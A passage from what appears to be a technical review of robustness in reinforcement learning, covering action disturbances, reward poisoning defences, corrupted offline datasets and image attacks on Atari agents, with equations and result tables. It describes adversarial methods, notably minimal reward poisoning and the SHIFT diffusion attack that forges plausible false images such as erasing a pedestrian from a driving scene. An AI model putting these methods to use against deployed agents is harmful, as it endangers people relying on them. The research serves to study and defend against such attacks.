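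Suppose that training multiplies every command by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $v$, drawn afresh at each step. With sensor noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$ and motor noise of variance $\sigma_d^2$, the variance of the robot's position becomes

$$V=\frac{(1+v)\,k^2\sigma_n^2+\sigma_d^2}{2k-(1+v)\,k^2}$$

Minimising $V$ gives the best gain for each kind of training:

| Training | Best gain $k$ | Margin $2/k$ |
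|---|---|---|
| Sensor and motor noise, both of variance 1 | 0.618 | 3.24 |
| The same, with motor noise raised to variance 10 | 0.916 | 2.18 |
| As in the first row, with commands multiplied by a random factor from 0 to 2 | 0.500 | 4.00 |

Added motor noise pushes the robot off target whatever the command, so training with it favors stronger corrections. Multiplying the command by a random factor causes larger errors when the command is larger, so training with that favors gentler corrections. In this example, the stronger corrections reduce the robot's tolerance of a light load, while the gentler ones increase it. Whether training on disturbed actions helps against changed dynamics can therefore depend on how the actions are disturbed.

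### Avoiding hazards with a different mass and friction

The most detailed experiments come from Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2024), in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*. They trained a small simulated robot, called the guide, to move around without hitting hazards. The guide earned reward for covering distance and had to keep its safety violations below a limit. It later helped train a second agent, the student, in a world with different physics.

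During training, Zubia and colleagues mixed the guide's actions with either random noise or the output of an adversary that tried to raise the cost, giving the disturbance a weight $\alpha$ between 0.06 and 0.35. They then removed the disturbance and tested each guide in 64 versions of its world, which combined eight masses and eight friction levels from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The table shows each guide's average cost in its worst version. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest results from six guides trained at different values of $\alpha$.

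| Task | No disturbance | Random noise | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 805 | 2–874 | 39–880 |
| Five moving hazards | 863 | 91–843 | 211–773 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable objects | 537 | 90–859 | 166–700 |

In the second task, where the hazards move between rounds of training, all 12 guides trained with disturbances did better than the one trained without them. Across all three tasks, 12 of the 18 guides trained with random noise and 15 of the 18 trained adversarially had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed guide. This suggests that training on disturbed actions tends to help. But only two guides, both trained with random noise in the easiest task, stayed below their cost limit in every version.

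The results also depend heavily on chance. Zubia and colleagues trained one batch of guides and warn against drawing conclusions about the best $\alpha$. The baselines vary too. In a separate comparison of entropy bonuses, the guide with no bonus had worst-case costs of 147, 669 and 893 on the three tasks, compared with 805, 863 and 537 for the undisturbed guide in the table. Whatever their cause, these differences are as large as many of the apparent effects of training. An entropy bonus of 0.001 lowered the average cost in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third, while guides with bonuses of 0.1 or more failed to learn a proper policy.

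There is no matched agent here either. The paper reports that action perturbations consistently gave the best results in preliminary tests, but it gives no figures for them. Alternatives in the literature include adversarial forces and sensor noise. If training on disturbed actions did beat training directly on forces, transfer would be close to 1 or above it.

The theorem does not close this gap. It guarantees that a guide remains safe in the new world if the guide is safe under all dynamics within some distance of the original ones. Action training doesn't guarantee that condition, because it covers only changes that the robot's own actions could cause.

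### How far imitation explains the results

If imitation fully explained the protection, the protection should depend on whether the adversary is strong enough to reproduce the new dynamics. At full throttle, an adversary with weight $\alpha$ can reduce the executed command from 1 to $1-2\alpha$. By the earlier point-mass calculation, an adversary can imitate a body 1.5 times as heavy once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.17. The adversarially trained guides show no consistent improvement at that value. In the hardest task, the average cost over all 64 versions was 45 to 49 for the two guides with weaker adversaries and 66 to 144 for the four with stronger ones.

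The most difficult conditions combined a heavy robot with low friction. A robot that turns on a slippery floor keeps sliding in its old direction. An action adversary can't imitate this slide, because neither throttle nor steering can push the robot directly sideways. Some guides still coped well. They may have learned to keep a greater distance from hazards, which helps whether a disturbed command or a slippery floor sends the robot off course.

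It would not help much in a task without hazards to avoid, such as balancing a pole, which could be one reason for the failure on InvertedPendulum. Adversarial training can also make performance worse when the physics changes a lot, as it did for the mixed-trained agents in Erdem and Üre's tests with extreme masses and damping.

Tests with students show that a cautious guide does not always teach well. The student normally chose the actions, and the guide took over when a safety violation occurred. In the task with five hazards, a guide trained with random noise of weight 0.29 kept a student almost completely safe from the start, even with the heavy robot on a slippery floor. A guide trained without noise did worse, and its student took longer to reach a similar return.

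But in the task with one hazard, the guide trained at the same noise level gave a very different result. On its own, its cost stayed at or below 3.2 in all 64 versions. When it supervised a student that chose its actions partly at random, the cost in the first round was 19% lower on average than without a guide, but nearly three times as high in the worst version. This may be because the guide rarely got into trouble itself and so had little practice at getting out of it. With students that used a deterministic policy, the same guide lowered the cost by 63% even in the worst version.

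### When the training adversary is too strong

An agent can also become so cautious that it hardly does its task. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* compares the methods of Tessler and colleagues with ordinary TD3 and with a new action-robust method, OA-TD3:

| HalfCheetah | No attack | Strongest action attack |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,745 | 2,941 |
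| NR-MDP or PR-MDP, whichever scored higher | 1,461 | 676 |
| OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

On HalfCheetah, the older methods lost a smaller share of their return under attack than TD3 did, but their clean return was so low that they still scored far below TD3. They did much better on Hopper, with a clean return of 2,865 compared with TD3's 3,155. Part of the gap on HalfCheetah may come from the algorithm, since Tessler and colleagues built their methods on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3.

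OA-TD3 trains a policy to withstand action errors without training a separate adversary. It learns one estimate of the return under normal conditions and another under the worst action error at every future step, then trains the policy on a weighted mix of the two. When the two objectives conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update. OA-TD3 had higher returns than TD3 on all four robots when nothing was disturbed, so action robustness doesn't have to make an agent overcautious. But the main experiments disturb only the actions and don't test whether the protection extends to a changed mass or friction.

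*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different remedy, which limits an attack by how much of the task it leaves achievable. Let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best return available after an action without any attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best return available under the strongest attack. An attack is allowed only if the agent can still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+c\,\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

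where the designer chooses the share $c$. Suppose that crossing a narrow bridge is worth 100 in normal conditions and −20 under the strongest attack, while staying put is always worth 0. A planner that considers only the worst case never crosses. With $c=0.3$, every allowed attack must leave crossing worth at least $-20+0.3\times120=16$, so the agent still learns to cross.

The paper shows this on a grid where an adversary alters the dynamics. A standard robust planner with a large uncertainty set is too conservative to take the path to the goal, while the planner with $c=0.3$ reaches the goal.

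The larger experiments, on HalfCheetah, disturb only observations, and the paper leaves dynamics for future work. They therefore don't test transfer between these families, but they show how much the attack strength used in training matters. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust at that strength but did poorly when the attack was much weaker or much stronger. Agents trained on a range of strengths coped better, and those trained with $c=0.6$ did better still, both with and without attacks. If robustness depends this much on attack strength within one family, results from a single strength are weak evidence about transfer to another.

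### From changed dynamics to disturbed actions and observations

Transfer in the opposite direction has less support from theory, since training on many masses gives no guarantee against an action adversary. The random factor that multiplied the position-holding robot's commands could equally represent a load that varies from step to step, so the same calculation describes training on changed dynamics. For this robot, training on varying loads lowers the best gain from 0.618 to 0.5. The lower gain helps against false observations, reducing the variance of the robot's position from 0.45 to 0.33 when only the sensor is noisy, but it does harm against disturbed actions, raising the variance from 1.17 to 1.33 when only the motor is noisy.

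The cart-pole results are compatible with this but can't confirm it, because the test in which domain randomisation beat PPO combined observation and action noise.

The size of an agent's commands is also relevant, because an error proportional to the command does less damage when the command is small. Mandlekar and colleagues measured the average squared command of agents trained on adversarially varied parameters. It was lower than that of ordinary agents on the inverted pendulum (0.015 compared with 1.413) and Walker (8.7 compared with 15.2), but higher on Hopper (4.6 compared with 2.2). Training on changed dynamics may therefore make an agent less sensitive to errors in motor strength on some robots and more sensitive on others. Smaller commands would not protect any of these agents from a constant push.

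## Do reward errors and corrupted training data behave differently?

False rewards harm an agent during learning, so a defence against them has to change the learning process. That defence can succeed completely without changing how the trained agent responds to a bad sensor or a weak motor.

### How one false reward spreads

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

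$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Suppose the delivery robot explores a side corridor with cells A, B and C that leads to an empty storeroom, where the episode ends. The true reward is 0 at every step, but in the first episode the training program wrongly credits 10 for entering the storeroom. The robot takes the same route in every episode, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The table shows its estimates for continuing along the corridor, which start at 0.

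| After episode | At A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (false reward) | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 0.63 |

The only false reward came in the first episode. Each correct reward halves the error at C, but the error at A is still growing in the fourth episode. If the correct turning at A has an estimated value of 1.2, the robot starts to prefer the side corridor after the fourth episode.

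This robot would eventually recover, because it keeps receiving correct rewards. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset trains on the same false records on every pass. If a fifth of the records for entering the storeroom show a reward of 10, the estimates settle at about 2 for C, 1.8 for B and 1.62 for A, and more training doesn't correct them.

### Correcting random flips

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, showed how to remove this bias when the errors are random and their rates are known. Let the true reward be either $r_+$ or $r_-$. A true $r_+$ appears as $r_-$ with probability $e_+$, and a true $r_-$ appears as $r_+$ with probability $e_-$. The agent replaces each reward it receives with

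$$\hat r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+-e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}&\text{if it received } r_+\\[2ex]\dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_--e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}&\text{if it received } r_-\end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot earns 1 for docking, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other step, with $e_+=0.3$ and $e_-=0.2$. Without a correction, docking earns 0.7 on average and every other step earns 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$, driving around forever is worth 20, so the robot learns never to dock. The correction turns a received 1 into 1.6 and a received 0 into −0.4. Docking now averages $0.7\times1.6-0.3\times0.4=1$ and every other step averages $0.2\times1.6-0.8\times0.4=0$, which match the true rewards.

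The method adds noise. The two possible reward values are now 2 apart instead of 1, and the upper bound on the amount of data needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, which is 4 here. When the two error rates add up to 1, the received reward carries no information and the formula divides by zero. For more than two reward values, the method uses the inverse of a matrix of error rates. In tests on five Atari games, it raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

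The correction assumes that the error rates are the same in every state. If these rates are unknown, the agent can estimate them by comparing repeated rewards for the same state and action, but only if the true reward for that pair never varies.

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the same values as Q-learning with true rewards. Even if the correction works perfectly, it therefore produces an ordinary undefended agent, whose transfer to every other perturbation family is zero by definition.

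### Defending against deliberate poisoning

An attacker who chooses which rewards to falsify is not limited to fixed error rates. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider one who wants the agent to adopt a particular policy $\pi_\dagger$. The attacker makes the smallest change to the true rewards $\bar R$ that puts this policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by a margin $m$:

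$$\min_R\|R-\bar R\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_R(\pi_\dagger)\ge\rho_R(\pi)+m\ \text{ for all }\pi\ne\pi_\dagger$$

where $\rho_R(\pi)$ is the policy's return under rewards $R$, scaled by $1-\gamma$.

The defence relies on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. Suppose there is one state, where turning left earns 1 and turning right earns 0, and the attacker wants the robot to turn right with a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this sets the rewards to 0.45 for left and 0.55 for right. A robot that trusts these rewards always turns right and earns nothing. A defender who knows the margin sees that the gap is exactly 0.1 and infers that the true rewards are $0.45+x$ for left and $0.55-x$ for right, for some $x\ge0$. If the robot picks each direction half the time, it earns 0.5 on average whatever $x$ is, and no other policy has a better worst case. The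 safe choice is therefore to randomise, as in the reward theorem for maximum-entropy training.

In general, the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards. In a four-state example, the defence scored 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the undefended agent and 0.34 for the best policy. (The figure's caption gives the undefended agent's true and poisoned scores in the opposite order, which would make the defence worse than nothing.)

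The guarantee depends on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. If the attacker had changed the rewards to 0 and 1, the gap would be 1 instead of 0.1, and a defender looking for a gap of 0.1 would find no sign of tampering. When the margin is unknown, Banihashem and colleagues have the defender assume an upper limit on it. The defender also has to know the true transition function. The uncertainty set contains only alternative reward functions, so a policy chosen this way can fail if a sensor or motor fails.

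### Corrupting a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a recorded dataset, without further interaction with the environment. Each record contains an observation, an action, a reward and the next state, so researchers can corrupt one element at a time and compare all four perturbation types within one training procedure.

Corrupting training data differs from attacking a running agent. When an adversary disturbs a robot's motor, the environment responds to the disturbed command. But when someone falsifies an action in a dataset, the recorded next state still reflects the action the robot took, so the dataset pairs that state with an action that didn't cause it.

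In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 30% of the records for three simulated robots. Random corruption added noise of up to one standard deviation to observations, actions or next states, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption used the most harmful values found within one standard deviation of the original observations, actions or next states, and reversed the sign of rewards.

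They paid most attention to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values from the recorded actions and then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones that seem better than average. Their method, Robust IQL (RIQL), adds three defences to IQL. EDAC trains many value networks and avoids unfamiliar actions for which the networks give differing estimates. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots in undisturbed environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

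| Corrupted element | EDAC, random | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Corrupted next states damaged IQL the most. RIQL prevented most of this damage, and under random corruption it was instead most vulnerable to corrupted observations. EDAC tolerated corrupted actions better than IQL or RIQL but learned almost nothing when observations or next states were corrupted, so an algorithm's tolerance of one kind of corruption can be a very poor predictor of its tolerance of another.

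False rewards did little damage partly because of the attacks chosen. Replacing 30% of rewards with random numbers that average zero turns a true reward $r$ into $0.7r$ on average, and reversing 30% of them gives $0.7r-0.3r=0.4r$. Both averages still rank all policies correctly. When Yang and colleagues also doubled the size of the reversed rewards, the average shrank to $0.1r$, and IQL's score on the Walker robot fell from 73.5 to 22.9. RIQL still scored 81.1. A targeted attack like the one Banihashem and colleagues studied could change the ranking, but this benchmark doesn't include one.

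The most harmful element to corrupt also depends on the learning algorithm. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, tested the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the recent history and a target for the total remaining reward. With small datasets and random corruption, its average score was 46.0 with false states, 50.9 with false rewards and 38.5 with false actions. Under adversarial corruption of the actions, it scored 22.1. The model learns to predict the recorded actions, so errors in them affect it directly.

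### Which defence helps with which element

RIQL's simplest component rescales every observed quantity to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that quantities with large values don't dominate. This helped against all four types of corruption.

The second component replaces the squared error in the value update with the Huber loss, where $x$ is the gap between the estimate and its target:

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta)&\text{if }|x|\le\delta\\|x|-\delta/2&\text{if }|x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

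With $\delta=1$, an error of 20 shifts the estimate no more than an error of 1. In the storeroom example, where a fifth of the records show a reward of 10, the estimate at C settles at 0.25 instead of 2. But the loss can't distinguish erroneous rewards from rare real ones. If the storeroom really did contain a reward of 10 on one visit in five, the estimate would still be 0.25, which would be far too low.

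RIQL also trains three or five value networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. False records tend to make these estimates more spread out. Suppose five networks give estimates of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for one action, and 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 for another. Both average 10, but the 0.25 quantile is 9 for the first and 5 for the second. The second action therefore gets less weight when the policy learns to imitate the data.

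When Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time, the Huber loss was more useful against false rewards and next states, and the quantiles were more useful against false observations and actions. This grouping makes sense because rewards and next states both enter the target $r+\gamma V(s')$, so a false value of either can make the target extreme. A false next state is often worse, because the network may assign it a very wrong value, and later updates spread that error. The policy learns to associate observations with actions, so errors in either corrupt the imitation step.

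A single defence can therefore cover two families if their errors enter the learning algorithm at the same point. This relation differs from the earlier translations between families, which concern the problem the trained agent faces.

The scores probably overstate how well RIQL would perform with one fixed setting, because Yang and colleagues tuned it separately for each robot and corrupted element. A $\delta$ of around 0.1 usually worked best for corrupted observations and actions, and 1 for corrupted next states. Someone with a real dataset may not know which element is corrupted.

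Xu and colleagues made similar choices in their Robust Decision Transformer. It randomly drops features from its internal representation and gives less weight to recorded actions and rewards that it predicts badly. It also replaces the worst-predicted values with its own predictions, but only for the element known to be corrupted. Its average scores with corrupted states, actions and rewards were 53.6, 56.3 and 63.5, compared with 25.4, 28.0 and 34.7 for RIQL. These datasets were small, which favours this kind of model. On the full datasets for three robots, the Robust Decision Transformer scored 53.3 and RIQL 47.0, though RIQL may not have finished learning.

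### Corrupting everything together

RIQL's mixed test independently corrupted each of the four elements in 20% of records, so only about 41% of records were entirely correct. RIQL beat the other methods by a wide margin, and removing the Huber loss hurt its performance most.

A later study gives a less favourable picture. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared false observations alone with a mixture of false observations, actions and rewards, each affecting 30% of the data. They left the next states correct. These are averages over three robots:

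| Method | Observations, random | Mixture, random | Observations, adversarial | Mixture, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 13.8 |
| RIQL | 33.5 | 34.4 | 43.2 | 33.2 |
| IQL with flat value function | 46.1 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 28.2 |

Under random corruption, adding false actions and rewards to false observations did no clear further harm, and RIQL was no better than IQL on this mixture. RIQL's largest gain in the original tests was against false next states, which the mixture does not include. Under adversarial corruption, the mixture did much more harm than false observations alone. In the earlier tests, adversarially chosen actions had also hurt IQL far more than random ones.

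The last row shows IQL with an optimiser that searches for value-network weights where small changes barely affect the training error. This flatness is related to the flat maximum that Lee and Yoon studied, but using the optimiser on the policy network instead of the value network lowered the score. On the value network, the optimiser also raised RIQL's average score, though RIQL's score fell in 4 of 12 settings. Many of these differences are uncertain because each setting had only three training runs.

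Other successors differ mainly in how they treat suspect data. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, which estimates a distribution of returns and gives less weight to records that make that distribution more uncertain. *ADG* (2025) repairs the dataset with a diffusion model before training. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests only corrupted actions, replacing 20% to 40% of actions with random ones. Its method did best at every corruption level on a task with a robot arm and a cube, but on a maze task it overtook its strongest rival only at 40%.

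### From corrupted data to deployment

Nearly all of these scores come from undisturbed environments. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) criticizes RIQL and similar work for this, because they address robustness during training but test the finished agents without an attack. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends the corruption to a second phase, when the agent continues learning online, but this is still corruption during learning.

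Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the algorithm DROCO in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*. DROCO learns from a large dataset recorded under the wrong physics, such as in an inaccurate simulator, and a smaller one from the real target environment. It has to handle the mismatch in dynamics during training and further changes in dynamics after deployment.

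DROCO first trains several models on the target data to predict the next state. For each record from the wrong physics, it compares the value of the recorded next state with the lowest value among the predicted ones, and subtracts a multiple of the difference from the recorded state's value. If the recorded state is worth 10 and the predicted ones are worth 9, 8 and 7, the difference is 3. With a multiplier of 1, the update uses 7, and with a multiplier of 0.5 it uses 8.5. A Huber loss limits the effect of remaining large errors.

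The theory behind this step replaces a worst case over transition functions with a worst case over nearby next states. Qiao and colleagues call these changes to the next state "state perturbations". Like Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, they do not use the term for false observations.

In the normal target environment, DROCO had the highest score in 9 of 16 tests with altered joint ranges in the training data. Qiao and colleagues then disturbed the HalfCheetah robot after training. The scores in the last two columns follow from the percentage losses they report:

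| Method | No disturbance | Mild change of body shape | Strongest attack on the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGDF | 47.6 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 29.9 | 21.0 |
| DROCO | 67.4 | 39.0 | 41.9 |

DROCO did best under both disturbances even though OTDF started with a higher score, so general skill does not explain DROCO's lead. DROCO's score fell 19% under a mild restriction of the joints, a kind of change present in the training data, and 42% under the change of body shape. Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the training data, which contained no changes of body shape. That is plausible, but the change of body shape may simply be a harder test. The main experiments include no disturbed observations, actions or rewards.

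Xu and colleagues tested across perturbation families by training agents on corrupted states, actions or rewards, or on all three, and then adding noise to the observations at deployment. When all three were corrupted, RIQL and the ordinary Decision Transformer lost much of their performance as the noise grew. RORL, a method designed for noisy observations at deployment, failed because it could not learn from the corrupted data. Each of these methods defended against only one of the two problems, while the Robust Decision Transformer remained stable under both.

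One version of this test trains agents on false rewards, then gives them false observations. The Robust Decision Transformer again did best on simulated kitchen and hand-manipulation tasks, but this doesn't show that learning from false rewards made it robust to false observations. All the agents had learned from false rewards, so its advantage could come entirely from its design, such as randomly dropping features. The stronger of the two observation attacks also used errors chosen to mislead a separate IQL policy, so it might have missed the Robust Decision Transformer's weaknesses. Measuring transfer would require a comparison with the same model trained on correct rewards.

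No published study appears to have trained agents on false rewards alone and then tested them under disturbed actions or changed dynamics. Agrawal and colleagues included reward noise in their curriculum, but they tested their teams only on perturbation families used in training.

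## Does robustness transfer even within the observation family?

An agent that withstands small errors in every pixel can fail when the whole image becomes slightly brighter, even though both changes are observation perturbations. If protection against one often fails to cover the other, its failure to cover disturbed actions is weaker evidence that the difference between observations and actions is what prevents transfer.

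Barbara and colleagues' smooth Pong agents withstood three kinds of image attack, but all three added small errors to the pixels. Rotating, blurring or brightening the whole image is a harder test.

### Small pixel errors and ordinary image changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, ran this test on Atari games. The ordinary agents used double DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks. The defended agents used one of two methods, SA-DDQN or RADIAL. SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the training objective, which is, apart from a lower limit,

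$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\max_{a\ne a^*}Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\Big]$$

where $B(s)$ contains every image within the pixel budget of the true image $s$, and $a^*$ is the agent's preferred action at $s$. The penalty is positive if some image within the budget would make another action look better. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on the action values over the same set of images and penalises overlap between them. Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, though neither needs a second learned policy.

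The test used six changes that require no knowledge of the agent: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation by a few degrees, a shift of one or two pixels, compression artefacts, and a slight change of perspective. Korkmaz measured the damage as

$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{score under the change}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the lowest possible score. These are the averages over ten runs:

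| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
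| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every agent fails at these strengths, so most rows don't show which kind of agent is more robust. The one large difference is in BankHeist, where blur hardly affected SA-DDQN, a defended agent.

Korkmaz then varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes, and concluded that ordinary agents were more robust than adversarially trained ones over a wide range. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel brought the impact close to 1 for the adversarially trained agent but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. This would be negative transfer within a single family. It is compatible with the table, because a difference can appear at weak settings and disappear once the change is strong enough to make both agents fail.

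Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on corrupted photographs, especially those with fog or altered contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also found lower accuracy with fog and altered contrast, and slightly lower accuracy with altered brightness.

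### Broad changes and fine detail

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies describe broad variation, such as overall brightness, and high ones describe differences between neighbouring pixels. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used this decomposition to study how SA-DDQN changes an agent.

The study searched for the smallest image change that made an agent choose a different action, and kept only changes below 1/255 of the full range at every pixel. This limit is SA-DDQN's certified budget, and the search still succeeded against defended agents, so the defence left gaps even within that budget. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that fooled the defended agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ordinary agents.

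Korkmaz infers that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes. The spectrum alone can't establish this, because it shows only which weakness is easiest to exploit. Suppose a high-frequency change of size 1 or a low-frequency change of size 3 is enough to fool an ordinary agent. If adversarial training raises the first threshold to 10 and leaves the second at 3, the smallest successful change becomes a low-frequency one, although the agent is no more sensitive to low-frequency changes than before. The brightness experiment is better evidence that sensitivity actually increases.

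The frequency account also fits the blur result, since an agent that relies less on fine detail should lose less performance when blur removes it. It fits the compression result less well, because compression also removes fine detail, yet it ruined the performance of the SA-DDQN agents in both games.

The 2021 study also set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much the value of the agent's chosen action fell. It measured how widely this sensitivity was spread by dividing the sum of the drops by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $n$ pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, this ratio is $\sqrt n$. In Pong it was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the defended one, equivalent to about 2,500 and 4 equally important pixels. In Freeway the equivalent pixel counts were about 2,900 and 420. The two agents were also often sensitive to pixels in different places,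 so Korkmaz concludes that the training removes some weaknesses and creates others.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) found a similar result with a different method, which looks for the single pattern of pixel changes that most affects an agent's decisions over whole episodes. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the defended agents' sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next.

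The pattern depends on how the images are disturbed. The study took the pattern found under each disturbance and measured its effect on normal images, as a percentage of the effect of the most damaging pattern for those images. In Freeway, the pattern from a targeted pixel attack scored 95% and the pattern from rotation scored 14%. In Pong, the pattern from the same attack scored 4% and the pattern from compression scored 49%, the same as the pattern from a second undisturbed run. Training that removes the weaknesses exposed by pixel attacks may therefore leave those exposed by rotation in place.

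### A limit of scope or a cost of training?

In SA-DDQN's defense, these changes are far larger than any it trained on, and its certified guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee holds only if each pixel changes by at most one level on a scale from 0 to 255. Adding 3.1 levels is about three times that limit, and adding 20 is twenty times. Shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a white object white, a change of 255 levels.

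That reply explains why the training might not help, but not why a defended agent would do worse than an ordinary one, which has no guarantee. If the brightness result is general, the training has a limited scope and can also make agents perform worse outside it.

A later test suggests it isn't general. Sun and colleagues tried four of the changes on DQN, SA-DQN (the same defence under a shorter name) and DMBP. DMBP reconstructs the true image from recent observations using a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The undisturbed DQN agent scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

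| Change | Pong: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP | Freeway: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN outscored DQN in five of the eight comparisons, including the two with altered brightness and contrast, and lost in two. The small gaps are uncertain because most scores for these two agents have a reported spread of zero, which may mean the runs repeated the same episode. But SA-DQN's 32-point lead in Pong is hard to reconcile with a general weakness to brightness changes. Whether the training helps or harms seems to depend on the game and the strength of the change.

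Korkmaz argues that pixel distance is the wrong way to measure the size of a perturbation. The 2023 study instead uses LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two images and roughly matches human judgements of similarity. A separate experiment on five games compared perturbations rather than training methods. By my count, the ordinary change was closer to the original images than a targeted pixel attack was in 27 of the 30 combinations of game and change. In Pong, the perspective change had a distance of 0.014 from the original images and the attack 0.613, and both reduced the score to almost the minimum.

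But that attack was probably much stronger than the ones SA-DDQN trained against. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured LPIPS distances of 0.002 to 0.003 for attacks within the 1/255 budget, and 0.035 to 0.35 for the four changes in the table. So at least in that game, the ordinary changes are also well outside the trained range in perceptual distance. Sun and colleagues add that people can easily spot the larger rotations and shifts in Korkmaz's Pong tests.

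### False images that look real

Brightening or rotating a Pong image leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles. Sun and colleagues' SHIFT attack moves the ball. It changes the meaning of an image, in that the closest image the game could produce shows a different situation.

SHIFT starts from random noise and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a false image in a few steps:

1. The model removes noise, guided by the last four images and actions, so that the result looks like a plausible next image.
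2. The attack adjusts the image so that the agent will choose an action with a low value in the true state.
3. A second network, trained on normal images, measures how unrealistic the result is, and the attack corrects it.

SHIFT-O bases each image on what has really happened, and can remove a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate street scene. SHIFT-I bases each image on the false images the agent has already received, which gradually form an imaginary history. A driving agent may then act as if it had already passed a crosswalk that is still ahead. Generating one image takes about 0.2 seconds. The attacker needs to know the true state and the agent's policy and defences.

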